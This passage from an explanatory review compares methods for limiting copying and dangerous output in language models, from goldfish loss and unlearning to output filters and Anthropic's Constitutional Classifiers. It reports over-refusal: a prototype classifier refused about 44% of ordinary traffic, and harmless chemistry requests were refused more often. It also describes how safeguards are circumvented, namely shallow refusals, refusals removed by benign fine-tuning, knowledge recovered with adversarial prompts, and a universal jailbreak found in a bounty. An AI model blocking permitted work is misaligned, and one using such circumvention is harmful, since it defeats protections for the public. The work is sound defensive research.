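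The skipped tokens have to be the same each time a passage appears. If the software chose them at random, a model trained on the passage often enough would eventually learn every token. The goldfish loss instead selects them using a hash, a number calculated from the preceding tokens, so the same tokens are skipped in every copy of the passage.

Small differences in probability compound over a long passage. Suppose the model gives each memorised token a probability of 99.9% and each skipped token 95%, and the software skips one token in three. The chance of reproducing the whole passage is then:

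| Length of passage | Ordinary training | Goldfish loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 98.4% | 75.3% |
| 50 tokens | 95.1% | 41.1% |
| 500 tokens | 60.6% | 0.01% |

In practice the effect can be large even when the software skips far fewer tokens. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested 8-billion-weight models trained 128 times on the test passages, including a goldfish model whose training skipped only 2% of tokens. The researchers scored the outputs with Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original appears in the same order, allowing for gaps. The ordinary model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish model stayed below 0.4 and did about as well on ordinary tasks.

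Apertus used the same rate at a much larger scale. Both models scored about 0.18 on passages they had seen 128 times, no higher than on passages they had never seen. In the 70-billion-parameter model's 500-token outputs, the longest exact match averaged six or seven tokens, compared with five for unseen text.

The method works best when it is used from the start of training. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes using it to further train models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Exact reproduction fell to about the level for control passages, but it rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already memorised the skipped tokens during its original training.

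The goldfish loss also fails when slightly different versions of a text circulate. A changed line break alters the hash, so the software may skip a token in one version and teach it in another. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that Apertus closely reproduced 22 of 10,672 passages, with scores of at least 0.7. All 22 came from works that appear widely online, including Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These are in the public domain, but the method could fail to protect a heavily quoted modern novel in the same way. It also doesn't answer the legal argument, because the developer still copies every work to train on it.

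### What leaving works out costs

Respecting opt-outs has so far had little effect on models' general ability. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with and without text from sites that had opted out by January 2025. Average scores across ten general tests differed too little to mean much: 42.5% for the model trained on everything, 42.8% for the one trained without opted-out sites, and 42.6% for one that also excluded 1,158 news publishers.

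Medicine was an exception. After training a model on 1.6 trillion tokens, the researchers put the excluded medical sites back into the training data for a final 100 billion. The model scored 63.0% on a biomedical test, compared with 61.4% without those sites, and 46.9% on a set of health and science questions, compared with 44.5%. The same addition made little difference in a much shorter training run.

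Fan and colleagues suspect that smaller publishers and republished articles make up for most of what the large publishers withdraw. If so, the loss in model performance is small only because other sites have not opted out. The experiment cannot show what would happen if most of the web did.

Restricting training to licensed text removes far more data. The best evidence on how this affects performance comes from Comma, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models that Kandpal and colleagues trained on the Common Pile. They compared each model with others of similar size, trained by other developers on the same number of tokens but not limited to licensed text. They also included Qwen3 8B as a more modern reference point.

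| Model | Training tokens | General knowledge (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Programming (HumanEval) | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, licensed only | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| Comma, licensed only | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
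| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM 7B | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Comma matched the models it was compared with on average and did well on knowledge and programming. It did badly on everyday situations, probably because openly licensed collections contain few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. But the models it matched date from 2023 and early 2024, and their developers had used older datasets and methods.

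A fairer test is to train the same model on different data. Kandpal and colleagues did this with a 1.7-billion-weight model, which scored an average of 40.8% when trained on licensed text and 43.7% when trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of web pages. The gap of about three points is modest, but each model saw only 28 billion tokens, too few for a shortage of licensed text to have held any of them back.

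Using only openly licensed text might limit model performance at larger scales. Qwen3's training run was nearly 80 times the size of the cleaned Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues caution against direct comparison with Qwen3 because it had so much more training, but a developer limited to open licences could not match that run without repeating the data to an extreme degree. The supply of openly licensed text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

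More recent work has not closed the gap. *MixtureVitae* (2025) presents a 211-billion-token dataset that produced better models than other permissively licensed collections, but the dataset supplements expressly licensed material with text the paper calls "risk-mitigated". *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma 1.8B, trained only on the Common Pile. The model scored best among open models of its size but below the 7-billion-parameter Comma models.

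The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model is a larger-scale example of training that honors opt-outs. It scored 65.2% on general knowledge, compared with 75.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 83.3% for Qwen2.5 72B, though it matched Llama on a set of language-understanding tests. Opt-outs are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The developers devoted about 40% of the data to languages other than English, and suspect a poorly chosen training setting hurt the model's performance.

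Developers could pay for the works they lack. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote pretraining data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Negotiating with millions of owners would also be difficult. Utsunomiya and colleagues propose central bodies that would charge developers a standard fee and share it among authors. This would simplify licensing, but perhaps only the richest developers could afford it.

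### Surviving copies, bad records and late claims

Blocking a publisher's website does not remove its articles from the rest of the web. After Fan and colleagues applied the opt-outs, the share of documents containing a 50-word match with *New York Times* articles fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles. When they prompted the two models with the openings of *Times* articles, the longest exact match was on average only about 8% shorter for the model trained with the opt-outs applied.

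To find the other copies, a developer has to search for the text itself, which requires knowing what to look for. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) points out that copyright databases are incomplete and split between countries. New work also appears constantly, and its owners often haven't had time to opt out.

Licence labels are also unreliable. People repost protected works under open licences they have no right to grant, a practice known as licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues rejected several well-known sources because they could not be confident that the copyright holders had supplied the licences. A label may also cover less than it seems to. The licence on a large web dataset often applies to the collection but not to the documents in it, and a Creative Commons notice on a web page may refer only to a photograph.

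Such errors carry over from one dataset to the next. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that the label on one of the model's training datasets allowed commercial use, although the dataset was derived from one that did not allow it.

Even with accurate records, quotations are hard to filter. Public-domain US government documents may quote books still in copyright, and a review may reproduce a paragraph of the novel it discusses. Deleting every match will remove lawful and useful writing, but allowing short quotations may let through enough of them, across thousands of pages, for a model to learn a famous passage. Encyclopedias and reviews also describe characters and plots, so a model may learn enough from lawful text to copy a work non-literally.

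Claims that arrive after training are the hardest to deal with. An owner may discover the use years later, or a supposedly open licence may turn out to be false. The developer can delete the work from the dataset, but the model keeps what it learned from the work. Utsunomiya and colleagues recommend saving the weights frequently during training, so that the developer can go back to a version saved before the model was trained on the disputed work and retrain from there.

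Returning to a point in training before the model saw a work helps if the work entered late. But developers usually shuffle web pages, so one publisher's articles are likely to be spread throughout the run, and going back to before the first of them would mean starting almost from scratch. Wei and colleagues advise putting sensitive text early, which may reduce memorisation but would also leave nearly all of the training to repeat if the owner objects. By Utsunomiya and colleagues' own reasoning, even full retraining would not undo the original copying, though it would stop the developer from continuing to benefit from it.

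## The case for acting during fine-tuning

A developer can fine-tune a finished model when a complaint arrives, but filtering the training data would mean retraining the model from scratch. Ohm recommends that lawmakers and judges look to fine-tuning to address most problems with generative AI.

### Ohm's argument

Ohm first asks how fundamental the unwanted behaviour is. A general slant may come from the mix of languages and countries in the pretraining data, so a developer may have to correct it during pretraining. His example is the Chinese government's complaint that Chinese companies' models lean towards Western and democratic views. Defaming one person or infringing one artist's style is far too narrow a problem to justify a new pretraining run. Most complaints, such as rudeness or racism, fall between these extremes, and Ohm prefers fine-tuning for them.

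Fine-tuning, unlike filtering, changes the model itself. It also needs few examples, because a pretrained model already represents language in great detail and has only one new thing to learn. Ohm cites an experiment in which 80 handwritten questions and answers made a model less likely to produce unwanted text. By contrast, making a model polite by cleaning its pretraining data would mean searching millions or billions of texts for rude passages, and the search would miss many of them and delete polite ones by mistake.

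Ohm uses Google's C4 dataset as an example of how filtering training data can go wrong. Google made C4 by taking a large archive of web pages and removing every page that contained any entry on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The image company Shutterstock had started the list to keep offensive suggestions out of its search box. Because the list included phrases such as "gay sex", Google disproportionately deleted websites about LGBTQ topics. Ohm doubts that the deletions removed much offensive material, and he thinks the missing pages may have left later developers with a less useful model to build on.

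Developers can also correct mistakes made in fine-tuning, whereas pretraining is too expensive to repeat. They can test a fine-tuned model, adjust it and test it again, adding each fix to the earlier ones.

Ohm's last reason is that statutes and court orders usually deal with systems that already exist. A rule that models must be "fair" or "unbiased" gives an engineer no specific instruction for pretraining. A judge who finds that a model copies one author's work will want to stop that and change as little else as possible, and Ohm thinks fine-tuning is precise enough to do this.

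He makes an exception for claims that pretraining itself violated copyright or European data protection law, since fine-tuning cannot remedy that. He also acknowledges that fine-tuning is imprecise, that people will keep finding ways around each fix, and that stopping a model from defaming someone might make it worse at mathematics.

### Refusal and preference training

To teach refusals by supervised fine-tuning, engineers pair harmful requests with written refusals and train the model to reproduce them. The software minimises

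L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request and yₜ is the t-th token of the refusal. The loss falls as the model gives each token of the refusal a higher probability. Nothing in the formula measures what the model knows about the subject, so the training can succeed while all the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation, a common version, needs no second model to score the answers. It minimises

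L = −log σ(β log[P(good)/P₀(good)] − β log[P(bad)/P₀(bad)])

P is the probability that the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability before this training began, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start, P equals P₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22.

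Preference training can also target copying, with the copied text as the "bad" answer. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,000 web passages that Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce closely, had a larger model paraphrase each one, and trained Llama to prefer the paraphrase. When the model was then given the openings of other passages, the share of continuations that matched more than half of the original fell from 15.6% to 1.6% for books and from 33.4% to 21.6% for web pages. But the model also lost nearly all its ability to quote public-domain books and poems on request, with its score falling from 26.5% to 1.5%.

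The researchers reduced this side effect in Tulu 3, a version of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned as an assistant. They trained it to follow an instruction that allowed or forbade copying. The model recalled famous texts about as often as before when copying was allowed. When copying was forbidden, it reproduced 7.6% of the web passages instead of 19.9%, though it became worse at following other instructions. The instruction can only turn copying back on if the text is still in the weights, so this training suppresses the text without removing it.

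Ordinary assistant training had already eliminated much of the copying. Before the researchers added any training against it, Tulu 3 reproduced 1.2% of the book passages, compared with 16.0% for the base model.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts with a forget set, which is text whose influence the developer wants to eliminate, and usually a retain set, which is text that represents what the model should still be able to do. *OpenUnlearning*, by Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), compares many unlearning methods.

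The simplest, gradient ascent, raises the model's loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. With a retain set, the software minimises

L = L(retain) − λ L(forget)

where λ sets the balance between the two. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so the software can go on raising it until the model produces gibberish. Negative preference optimisation keeps only the "bad" half of the preference formula and pushes less hard as the unwanted text becomes less likely, which makes collapse slower. SimNPO is a simplified version that doesn't need the original model for comparison. UNDIAL instead trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted tokens.

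RMU trains the model so that text on the forbidden subject produces random internal values, while text from the retain set produces nearly the same values as before.

Researchers often test these methods on invented facts that they have just fine-tuned into a model. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) warns that such facts are relatively isolated and may be easier to undo than knowledge from pretraining. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) created a more realistic benchmark from 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. Each test required a model to stop reproducing 50 works that it could already reproduce in part. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance, the usual threshold, of producing an exact continuation of 100 characters.

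The forget set was built in four ways. Three searched the training data for text matching the requested works, as a developer might. The fourth used the exact passages from the test, an advantage no developer would have. The table compares one of the three searches, keyword search, with the exact passages, using averages across three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

| Forget set | Method | Fall in extractable passages, requested works | Fall in extractable passages, other works | Change in general ability (points) |
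|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Exact passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Exact passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Exact passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

SimNPO lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a reasoning test by 37.6 points. UNDIAL, given the same exact passages to remove, nearly eliminated them with little loss of general ability, so serious damage is avoidable. But whenever a method suppressed the targeted works well, it also suppressed most of the other works.

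Jha and colleagues suspect this happens because works share so much text. They found pieces of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents. Its lyrics also appear in places such as a computer program and a sandwich review. A developer who wants only to avoid infringement may not mind suppressing other songs too. But most of the books in the benchmark came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mainly public-domain works, which a court has no reason to stop a model from quoting.

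Unlearning dangerous knowledge can similarly damage harmless knowledge of related subjects. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) wrote harmless questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones, 100 in biology and 100 in cybersecurity. After RMU training on biology, Zephyr 7B's score on the harmless biology questions fell from 98% to 47%. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell only about one point, to 57.6%. The broad test barely reflected the loss because few of its questions concern microbiology.

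The same researchers then tried to recover the dangerous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B with adversarial prompts. RMU was the most resistant, with the model scoring 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while a SimNPO model recovered to 60%. But the RMU model also scored 26% on the harmless biology questions, so it resisted attack by losing knowledge of the wider subject too. A language model wrote the questions and no human expert checked the biology ones, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a few bad questions are unlikely to explain falls this large.

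### Editing weights and adding a layer

A developer who knows exactly which passage a model reproduces can change a few weights directly. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edited individual neurons, small units whose contributions add up to the model's prediction. An active neuron contributes a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, which raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. They rewrote this list to lower the score of one token in the memorised passage, rather than switching the neuron off, which would remove all of its effects.

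For each neuron, the software chooses the change z that minimises

‖Wᵀz − δe‖²

Wᵀz is the resulting change in the score of every token in the vocabulary. The target, δe, changes the unwanted token's score by δ and leaves all the others unchanged. The solution is a compromise because changing one score usually changes others slightly. The full method looks for the places in a passage where an edit should achieve the most for its size, and makes at most five or twenty edits per passage.

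Hakimi and colleagues tested the method on 634 passages that OLMo 7B could continue almost exactly for 20 tokens. They generated 21 outputs for each passage and counted it as recoverable if any output came close to the original. They compared the method with REVS, an earlier method that makes about 376 edits per passage. They also checked how often an edit spoiled correct uses of the same tokens elsewhere, and what happened when they applied 100 requests to one model.

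| Method | Recoverable after separate requests | Other correct uses spoiled | Recoverable after 100 requests | Change in factual questions after 100 requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, up to 5 edits | 24.45% | 19.31% | 3.7% | −15.3 |
| New method, up to 20 edits | 2.05% | 53.34% | 0.3% | −16.2 |
| REVS | 32.02% | 4.06% | 26.0% | −0.8 |

The new method suppresses more but does more damage. Up to 50 requests, the five-edit version kept losses to about two points on each ability test, but they grew rapidly after that. One memorised novel may contain thousands of 20-token passages, so editing looks better suited to removing a leaked phone number than a publisher's catalogue. The method also did worse than REVS at preventing recovery on all three of the other models tested.

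The result also depended on how thorough the test was. When the test covered only each model's single most likely output, REVS seemed slightly better, with 12.6% of passages recoverable against 14.5% for the other method. A developer who relied on that test would have chosen REVS, which leaked more under a more thorough search.

In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) left the original weights unchanged and trained only a new layer, inserted just before the model chooses a token. Besides the usual prediction loss, the training penalises the layer for passing on too much detail. They hope this will block the exact wording of a book while letting general knowledge of language through.

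The extraction test used the same 0.1% threshold and overlapping stretches of text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of extractable passages fell from 1,506 to 106 for *Animal Farm* and from 1,454 to 48 for *The Fellowship of the Ring*. It fell much less for *Crime and Punishment*, from 1,432 to 957. Adding an ordinary layer without the penalty also cut the *Animal Farm* count, to 502, so part of the benefit came from disturbing the model's final calculations.

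Llama's general knowledge score fell from 64.0% to 59.8%, about the same as with the ordinary layer, while Qwen3 8B lost almost nothing. Each token took about 9% or 10% longer to generate. El Zein and colleagues state that their method made memorised text harder to extract but did not remove it from the weights. Since the original model remains intact behind the new layer, anyone who has the weights can leave the layer out. In that respect the layer is like a filter, and it lacks the permanence that Ohm values in fine-tuning.

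### Refusals that depend on their opening words

Refusal training can seem thorough while changing little more than how a model's answers begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base version, which had no refusal training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model that has learned only to open with an apology will therefore pass most safety tests.

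The researchers found signs that real refusal training works this way. In harmful answers, the predictions of trained and untrained models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Once an answer had started without a refusal, the trained models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time.

Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning encourage models to refuse only at the start of an answer. People who write example answers refuse at the start or not at all, because nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then declines. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model produces, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely goes on to produce harmful text that would be penalised.

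Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made it more resistant to several kinds of attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as the standard method, and that the effect lasted well beyond the opening words of a response. Shallow refusals are thus a flaw in common training practice that developers can reduce.

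### Refusals that weaken after harmless training

Companies often fine-tune a model for their own work, such as answering legal questions or writing code. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even harmless data can weaken refusals, though less than harmful data does. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, models that had refused almost every harmful request answered as many as 85.7% of them. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a company that checked only whether its model still worked could easily miss the change.

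Guo and colleagues compared the examples that conflicted most with safety training, those that conflicted least and a random selection, and all three did similar damage. This suggests that a company can't solve the problem by finding and removing the few unusual, conflicting examples that some researchers had blamed. Screening for harmful content doesn't help either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that the damaging examples contain nothing for a detector to catch.

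Guo and colleagues still found a signal favouring refusal inside the fine-tuned models, but a stronger signal in favour of answering overrode it in the last layers. This explains why the damage is easy to repair. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a refusal halved the rate of harmful answers without any training. Methods that restrict how fine-tuning changes the weights delayed the loss of refusals, but protected less as the training data grew.

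### How Ohm's premises have held up

Later work has damaged the premise of precision more than any other. Ohm expected fine-tuning to let a judge protect one author without affecting much else, but Jha and colleagues could not suppress 50 works without suppressing most of the others. Editing comes closer to that precision for single short passages, but not once requests accumulate. Orders about non-literal copying, such as Ohm's example of an artist's style, are even harder to carry out. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that unlearning tests concentrate on verbatim text and don't assess whether a model still imitates a style.

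Fine-tuning needs few examples, as Ohm claimed, but so does undoing it, which weakens his reason for preferring fine-tuning to filters. When a company runs the model on its own servers, users cannot remove the filter. But if the company lets customers fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, they can weaken its refusals by accident or on purpose. With an open-weight model, users can remove the filter immediately, and training the model on 100 harmless examples may remove its refusals. Fine-tuning is still more permanent than filtering because undoing it requires further training, but only a small amount.

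His claim that developers can repeat and correct fine-tuning holds up well for refusals, as long as the developer still controls the model and tests it after every change. It holds up less well for unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a series of unlearning requests may bring back material removed earlier or make the model less useful.

Ohm's criticism of pretraining filters was fair in the case of C4, whose filter removed whole pages over a single word. *Deep Ignorance* has since shown that a more careful filter can keep specialised biology out of a model with little loss of general ability, and that the resulting gap in knowledge survives far more training than refusals do. Ohm's argument still holds for rudeness and racism, which are spread through ordinary writing. His point about the cost of repeating pretraining and his exception for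 claims that training itself was unlawful also still hold.

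## The case for checking what goes in and comes out

A memorised novel does no visible harm while it stays in the model's weights. A user can get a free copy of the novel, or instructions for making a poison, only if the model produces the text and the company delivers it. Supporters of filters therefore want the main protection to be between the model and the user.

Supporters of these checks also value speed. If a publisher complained in the morning that a chatbot was reciting its article, the company could block the article by evening without retraining the model. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) calls this a copyright takedown, after the notices that copyright owners send to websites under US law.

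A filter also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps its abilities and knowledge. This matters because copyright doesn't protect facts. A chatbot may tell a user everything a news article reported, as long as it doesn't copy the article's wording. Unlearning, by contrast, tends to remove the facts along with the wording.

Filters can also screen text the model never trained on. Many chatbots search the web and put the pages they find in the prompt, and the model may then copy from those pages. Neither changing the training data nor unlearning can prevent this.

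### Matching answers against an index

The simplest output filter compares the model's answer with a list of protected passages. GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, has an optional filter that compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub. If they match or nearly match, the user never sees the suggestion.

Searching full copies of every protected work would be slow, so engineers often use a Bloom filter, a compact index that can test whether a phrase is on a list without storing the phrase. It starts as a long row of zeros. To add a phrase, the software calculates several hashes from it, treats each one as a position in the row, and changes the digit there to 1. To check a phrase, it calculates the same hashes and reads the digits at those positions. If any digit is 0, the phrase is not on the list. If all are 1, the phrase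 is probably on the list, though other phrases may have set those digits by chance. The filter can therefore flag a phrase that isn't on the list, but it never misses one that is.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced MemFree decoding, which checks this index each time the software chooses a token. When the model proposes a token, the software looks up the ten-token sequence made up of that token and the nine before it. If the index contains the sequence, the software sets the proposed token's probability to zero and chooses another, and the model continues from there.

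Suppose the index holds every four-word sequence from the sentence "The old lighthouse keeper counted seven ships before dawn". The model writes "The old lighthouse" and proposes "keeper", which would complete an indexed sequence, so the software blocks it and the model chooses "guard". The next three words, "counted seven ships", pass because no four-word sequence containing "guard" is in the index. The software then blocks "before", and the model chooses "by". The user receives "The old lighthouse guard counted seven ships by dawn".

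The sentence shares no four consecutive words with the original, yet any reader would recognise it. Matching shorter sequences would catch more copying but also block common phrases, while matching longer ones would let longer copies through.

The index can be small. For a training set of 800 gigabytes, Ippolito and colleagues needed 40.5 gigabytes to store every ten-token sequence, but only 1.6 gigabytes to store the repeated ones, which a model is most likely to memorise. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit brought by book authors, describes a similar method. OpenAI considered it infeasible to check every answer against all its training data, so it ran tests to find the passages its models were most likely to reproduce and put those in a Bloom filter. The company calls this filter a "fail-safe" to back up deduplication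 and refusal training.

BloomScrub, a later method, rewrites copied passages instead of blocking single tokens (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*). It indexes every sequence of 25 characters in the protected works, checks the finished answer against the index, and merges overlapping matches into longer quotations. If any quotation exceeds a chosen length, a language model rewrites the answer and BloomScrub checks it again. If several rewrites fail, BloomScrub refuses to answer, so no indexed quotation above the limit can reach the user.

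Requiring a long run of matches also solves the problem of false matches in Bloom filters. If each lookup has a 0.1% chance of a false match, an answer that needs 500 lookups has about a 39% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999^500). But a 50-character quotation contains 26 overlapping sequences, and 26 false matches in a row are extremely unlikely.

### Classifiers that read prompts and answers

An index is little use against dangerous advice, because a model can word the same advice in many ways. Companies instead train classifiers to judge what a text means. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented examples, which Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

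The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow and forbid. It allows an explanation of school chemistry, for example, but not advice on buying restricted chemicals. They then used a language model to generate thousands of prompts and answers of both kinds, translated and reworded them, and added known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned two language models on these examples, one to check the user's prompt and the other to check the answer as the main model generates it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if that likelihood gets too high.

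Anthropic then invited people to break a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly every question in a field. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None got detailed answers to all ten test questions, but the prototype was far too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot.

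A revised version was much more practical. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports, however, that one participant in a bug bounty found a universal jailbreak for the first-generation classifiers.

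Refusal training reduced harmful answers much less than the classifiers did on a sample of prompts from the prototype's testers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and ordinary refusal training lowered that only to 14%. Adding the classifier that reads prompts cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many testers had watered down their questions to get past the classifiers.

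Each first-generation classifier checked either the prompt or the answer, but some answers look harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore used a single "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious flaws, but cost 50% more to run than the two separate classifiers.

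To save money, the researchers added a first check called a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already calculates as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a stronger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide. In a month of real traffic, only about 5.5% of exchanges needed the stronger classifier. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because an alarm only triggers a second look. The two checks also tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either alone.

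| Version | Serious flaws found per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic estimates that the final version would add about 1% to the cost of running its Claude Opus 4 model. The fall in cost is large, but the gain in security is less certain. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version and found one serious flaw. At the previous version's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also describes the final version's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% improvement on the original 0.38%, but a rebuilt version of the older design,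 shown in the first row, already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show whose requests are refused. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for chemistry questions, and the newer probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than an ordinary classifier did. These checks leave the model's abilities intact, but chemists may not always be able to use them.

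### Instructions in the system prompt

A company can also tell the model not to copy. Microsoft, for example, used Bing Chat's system prompt to instruct it not to give answers that infringed copyright in books, news articles or song lyrics. Such an instruction makes a refusal or a paraphrase more likely. It costs almost nothing, takes effect at once and needs no list of protected works.

A developer can instruct a model not to copy text, but nothing checks whether the model follows the instruction. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on one set of news articles, the longest copied passage was 126 words with or without such an instruction. On another set, it was 64 words without the instruction and 106 with it. The instruction did reduce copying on average, but a company facing a lawsuit may care more about the worst answer than the average one.

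### Comparing the methods on the same texts

Wei, Shi and colleagues created a benchmark called CoTaEval to compare prompts, filters and unlearning. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on news articles until it had memorised some of them, then gave it the start of each article and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. They also asked it factual questions about the same articles, to see whether it had lost information that copyright doesn't protect.

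Researchers tested MemFree, several unlearning methods, and a filter named R-CAD. R-CAD searches a store of protected works for the passage most relevant to the request, then makes the model less likely to produce the words that passage would suggest.

| Method | Win rate against copying | Facts from the articles | General knowledge | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5% | 35.3% | 1.00 |
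| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4% | 34.0% | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2% | 35.3% | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5% | 35.3% | 0.53 |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9% | 27.9% | 1.00 |
| Unlearning by preference training | 66.2% | 28.3% | 33.1% | 1.00 |

The win rate is the chance that a method did better than another randomly chosen method on a random article and similarity measure. It only compares methods with each other, so 54.1% does not mean that the system prompt blocked 54.1% of copying.

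Unlearning by preference training prevented copying best, but the model lost nearly a third of its score on facts from the articles and half its score for conversation. The filters preserved more of the model's performance. R-CAD appears to cause no loss of knowledge, but only because the factual questions did not trigger it. When the researchers forced it to retrieve the right article each time, the score for facts fell to 5.7%.

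The ranking also changed with the model. When the researchers put news articles in the prompt, as a web search would, the system prompt scored 59.1% on Llama 2 7B and MemFree scored 45.7%. On Llama 2 70B, MemFree scored higher, with 62.8% to the system prompt's 28.4%. A company therefore can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

Zhang and colleagues later extended CoTaEval (2024) to look for the worst case by measuring the longest match between any answer and the original article.

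| Method | Longest match, first set of articles | Longest match, second set |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 126 words | 64 words |
| System prompt | 126 words | 106 words |
| R-CAD | 57 words | 44 words |
| MemFree | 18 words | 30 words |
| BloomScrub | 11 words | 11 words |

BloomScrub also left the model's answers to factual questions almost unchanged. In CoTaEval's ranking, MemFree had done barely better than no protection. It did far better by this measure because it breaks up long exact matches, but it leaves many near-copies.

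A newer method does without an index. *Anchored Decoding* combines an ordinary model with a "safe" one trained only on licensed text, such as TinyComma. The software blends their predictions for each token:

p = (1/Z) × p_safe^(λ/(1+λ)) × p_ordinary^(1/(1+λ))

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger λ gives the safe model more influence. Suppose there are only two possible next words. The ordinary model has memorised the passage and gives the original word a probability of 99%, while the safe model gives it 10%. The blend gives it 99% when λ is 0, 77% when λ is 1, and 38% when λ is 3.

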